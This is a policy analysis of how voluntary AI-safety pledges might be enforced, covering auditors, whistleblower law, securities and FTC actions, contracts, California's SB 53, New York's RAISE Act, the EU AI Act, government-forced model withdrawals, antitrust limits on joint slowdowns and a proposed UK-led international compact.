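The signed text had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies also "will aim to have" a board committee meet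 by then to review compliance.

The dates help because anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has an auditor. But there is no deadline for the auditors' findings, as Stan notes, and the standards due in January are the companies' own. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it a year to examine controls the company designed, keep the results private, and still meet the auditor deadline. Anthropic may have met it already, since the accord accepts an "evaluator" and METR has worked inside the company since October.

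### Customers and staff

Customers can stop buying from a company that breaks its pledge, which requires no legal action. But they may have no good alternative, and they have little reason to act on a skipped safety test if the danger falls mainly on other people.

Some subscribers have sued, but over what they got for their money. In November, a federal magistrate judge allowed part of a lawsuit accusing Anthropic of misleading customers about how much they could use Claude to go ahead (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*). Another group of subscribers is suing because it fears that AI companies will slow down. Paying customers may want more AI sooner, which would put them at odds with a promise to delay a release.

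Employees are much better placed to notice when a company breaks its pledge. According to a New York Times report that Duball cites, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the company ignored them. Employees can resign, complain to their managers or go to the authorities, but they usually can't stop a release.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives some AI company employees legal protection. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a developer may not stop a covered employee from disclosing information if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company is endangering public safety or breaking the Act. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. But the court can award only legal fees and an injunction, such as an order to stop the retaliation, according to Regulatory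 Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

The protection is also narrow. Legislators removed contractors from it late in the process, one of the changes that *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes. The Act covers employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects their reports to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but does not list private evaluators such as METR. A safety researcher who took a concern to METR instead might therefore have to rely on the company's own rules or on other laws for protection.

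### Investors

Securities law punishes false statements to investors, whatever their subject. An investor who sues for fraud must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, and that the investor lost money as a result. But when a company sells shares to the public for the first time, buyers can sue over an important false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

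Anthropic's planned stock market listing could value it at about $1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If it sold $50 billion of shares and their price fell by a tenth when buyers learned that a safety claim in the offering documents was false, the buyers could seek up to $5 billion. Few other penalties available against an AI company are nearly that large, so Anthropic's executives have good reason to be careful about what they tell investors, including the statement that AI has sped up research enough to meet the company's own threshold.

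A precedent comes from mining, where a dam owned by the Brazilian company Vale collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. Three years later, the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of misleading investors about the dam's safety, partly through fraudulent stability certificates from outside auditors. The SEC brought the case under a law that protects shareholders rather than people living below a dam. Vale settled in 2023 for about $56 million.

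A company can also avoid liability by disclosing risks to investors. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reports, and investors who have read a warning will find it hard to argue that the company hid the risk. A company that tells investors it is abandoning a safeguard has not deceived them, so securities law can enforce honesty about a safety promise but can't make the company keep it.

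### Consumer-protection agencies

Federal law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against a company that deceives its customers. The FTC has to show that the company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and could affect their choices, but it does not have to prove intent. Only the FTC can sue under this law, but most states have similar laws that their attorneys general enforce.

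Facebook's privacy promises show how the FTC can make a voluntary promise binding. The FTC accused the company of breaking those promises, and in 2012 Facebook accepted an order that required it to keep them and undergo regular outside assessments. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind, so the large penalty came only after the order was in place.

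AI companies may be at the start of the same process. The day after the accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating possible "unfair or deceptive acts" by AI companies, ABC News reported. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. That same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws. They accuse it of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press. These cases concern what companies told the public about their products, and none of the reports mentions a breach of the White House or Seoul commitments.

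A breach of the accord could become a deception case if a company claimed to have done something it had not. The signatories wrote that developing AI safely "builds trust with customers", which would help an agency argue that the promise mattered to buyers. A regulator would struggle to prove that an internal control was not "robust", but it could easily prove that a company had not hired an auditor it claimed to have hired. Missing the deadline would make a weaker case, unless the company had never intended to meet it.

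The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines with the companies. This puts the FTC in an awkward position, because he would be investigating companies that he is also persuading to cooperate.

### Contracts

To enforce a contract, someone must show that the parties agreed to definite terms, that each side gave something in return for the other's promise, and that the company broke the agreement. The accord is signed but would probably fail this test, because the government promised nothing in return and "robust" controls are too vague to be a definite term. Normally only the parties can sue for breach, and a member of the public injured by a model is not one. The brands in the Bangladesh garment agreement, by contrast, signed a contract that let unions take them to arbitration.

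Large customers could write a developer's safety promises into their own contracts. A government department that spends $200 million a year on a model could insist on seeing the outside auditor's report and on a right to cancel if the developer breaks its safety framework. The department could then learn of a breach and respond to it, provided it could manage without the model.

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring after it made a series of written undertakings, including that its safety committee would have the power to halt the release of a model. OpenAI needed the officials' consent, so it had a reason to offer terms that it might never have included in an ordinary pledge. The committee still belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit, and the undertaking does not require it to use its power.

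Many lawsuits over harm do not depend on a promise. After the Hugging Face incident, a legal group brought a class action against OpenAI under California's law on computer break-ins. In November, four nonprofit organisations asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business (which signed the accord as xAI) from developing or deploying new models. They are suing under the state's unfair competition law, Tom's Guide reports. Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property, and a judge may be reluctant to halt an entire industry. If the nonprofits won, the order would change far more than any pledge has.

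### How a law can make a company keep its own framework

A legislature can make a voluntary framework binding without writing detailed safety rules. It can require the company to publish a framework and follow it, and give a public official the power to sue if the company doesn't. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws based on frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

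| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
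| Who pays for supervision | Taxpayers | Large developers, through a levy | Taxpayers |

Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can ask a court to penalize a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, and the penalty can reach $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The law concerns catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines partly as the risk of a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage.

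Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If releasing a model a week early were worth $20 million to a developer, it would still come out far ahead after paying a $1 million penalty. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis, but that would also have been less than the developer's gain in this example. The bad publicity from a lawsuit might deter a company more than the penalty.

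The late amendments also removed the requirement that developers publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Developers instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. State officials can thus learn something about unreleased models, but the public has to trust them to act on it. From January 2027, the office must also publish yearly reports on serious incidents. ZwillGen notes that these will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may learn how many incidents there were without learning whether one company had most of them.

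Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 codifies what the large companies already claimed to do. That helps if the aim is to stop them from backing out, but each company still writes its own framework and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework for the California law and continues to treat its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy may not become a legal duty unless the compliance framework contains it too.

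Loose wording can defeat the law, as it defeated the checklists. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if such a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that its wording had been ambiguous, Fortune reported. The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can.

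*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own protections while officials verify their claims. It concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, although the report's call for stronger verification does not favor the companies. A week after the report, California proposed further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

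New York's RAISE Act has the same basic design as California's law, with two advantages. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and a levy funds the act's new office. Neither feature has been tested yet.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect their models from theft. The accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can do this. Under its safety chapter, companies write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and normally use independent outside evaluators.

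Signing the European code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Companies that don't sign the code therefore lose only an easy way to prove compliance, whereas a company that stays out of the White House accord has no promises to keep under it.

The Commission also has stronger powers than California's Attorney General under SB 53. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A company with yearly revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion. But the power to fine is only four months old, and the AI Act has no supervisory fee. The EU charges the largest online platforms such a fee under a different law, so it would know how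 to set up a levy for AI developers if governments agreed to one.

### When the government forces a withdrawal

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could remove an AI model from the market without any of these laws. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

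Export controls let the government require a company to get permission before giving certain technology to foreigners. They can be powerful against an online service, because the company can't easily keep out every foreign user. A developer that can't exclude them may have to close the service to Americans as well.

A developer asked to share a model or delay a release knows what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic, and may agree even though nothing in writing requires it to. Nuclear utilities similarly listened to their industry inspectors partly because a regulator could shut them down. The accord may have more force than its wording suggests, as long as the administration cares whether companies keep it.

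But officials can act against a company that has kept its promises and ignore one that has broken them. The public also can't judge their decisions. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. A secret standard leaves careful developers unsure what to do and lets officials favour one company over another. A new administration could drop the practice without changing any law, or use it for purposes unrelated to safety.

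Supporters of informal power can fairly reply that it was fast. The withdrawal took effect within days of the launch, while a court case can take years. A law could keep that speed by allowing an emergency order, but require officials to then publish their reasons and defend them before a judge.

### Why rivals may not be allowed to slow down together

Competition law makes it hard for AI companies to agree to limit how fast they develop AI. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among rivals to produce less is a classic example. Consumers usually benefit when companies race to offer a better product.

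A pact among AI developers to delay their models may break antitrust law even if its motive is good. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court rejected that defence, reasoning that the law does not allow companies to decide for themselves that competition is harmful. AI developers would be making a similar argument, although they could point out that their models endanger people who never bought them.

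Some forms of cooperation between AI companies carry more legal risk than others. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms that range from sharing accident reports and testing each other's models to pausing development together when a model crosses a danger threshold. A joint pause is the most likely to break the law because it restricts what all the companies can sell, whereas sharing an accident report leaves each company free to compete. A joint pause is also the form of cooperation that results from the race models support.

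On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, claiming that the companies had made an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Six days earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

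Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to what their complaint calls "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down by itself. Their lawyer also argues that private deals between powerful companies are a dangerous way to control AI. That is an argument for public oversight, although the plaintiffs want faster chatbots.

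To win, the users have to prove that the companies made an agreement and that it harmed competition. Similar public statements by four executives may not be enough, particularly if their companies kept releasing models. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI tried to leave the case by invoking arbitration against the users. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the judge refused in November to let it separate from the other companies. That ruling did not decide whether there was an agreement.

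The four companies now face two groups of plaintiffs in California. One wants to stop them from slowing down together, and the other wants a court to stop them from developing new models at all. The companies could comply with both demands, because stopping under a court order would not be an agreement among rivals. Slowing down to comply with a legal limit on the speed of development would not be one either.

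White House approval is weaker protection. Courts have long held that an agreement is not legal just because officials know about it. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards. Eleven days after the lawsuit, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that developers were "moving together as one", which was an unfortunate choice of words. Joint testing standards are probably legally safe if each company remains free to decide when to release, but a shared release date would be much riskier.

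Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI was already working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety. Kitson also describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, reportedly part of a defence bill, that would exempt companies from competition law when they share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. The exemption would make it easier for a company to warn a rival about an attack, but as described it would not cover an agreement to delay models.

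Felstead recommends borrowing from existing laws on information sharing and joint research, along with clearer guidance from regulators. Under one of those laws, courts must weigh a registered research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan before they start. Both options require companies to disclose their plans to officials. A broader exemption for joint pauses ought to require at least that, plus an end date and a public record, since companies could use meetings about a pause to fix prices or keep out a smaller rival.

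### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

A country's laws can't bind developers that stay out of its market, so some governments want an international agreement. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. It plans to use that position to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the prime minister's office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

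Two of these subjects, disclosure and independent checks, are the first things outsiders need. The list includes no fund to pay for the checks and no penalty for a country or company that ignores them. Negotiations have barely begun, so governments could still add both, but the G20 works by consensus and its declarations do not bind its members. The United States is a member, and Trump has called warnings about the dangers of AI a hoax.

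Britain also has little to enforce at home. Its AI Security Institute has no legal right to see developers' models and tests them by arrangement with the companies. In September, a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill, which could create that right without waiting for other countries. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).
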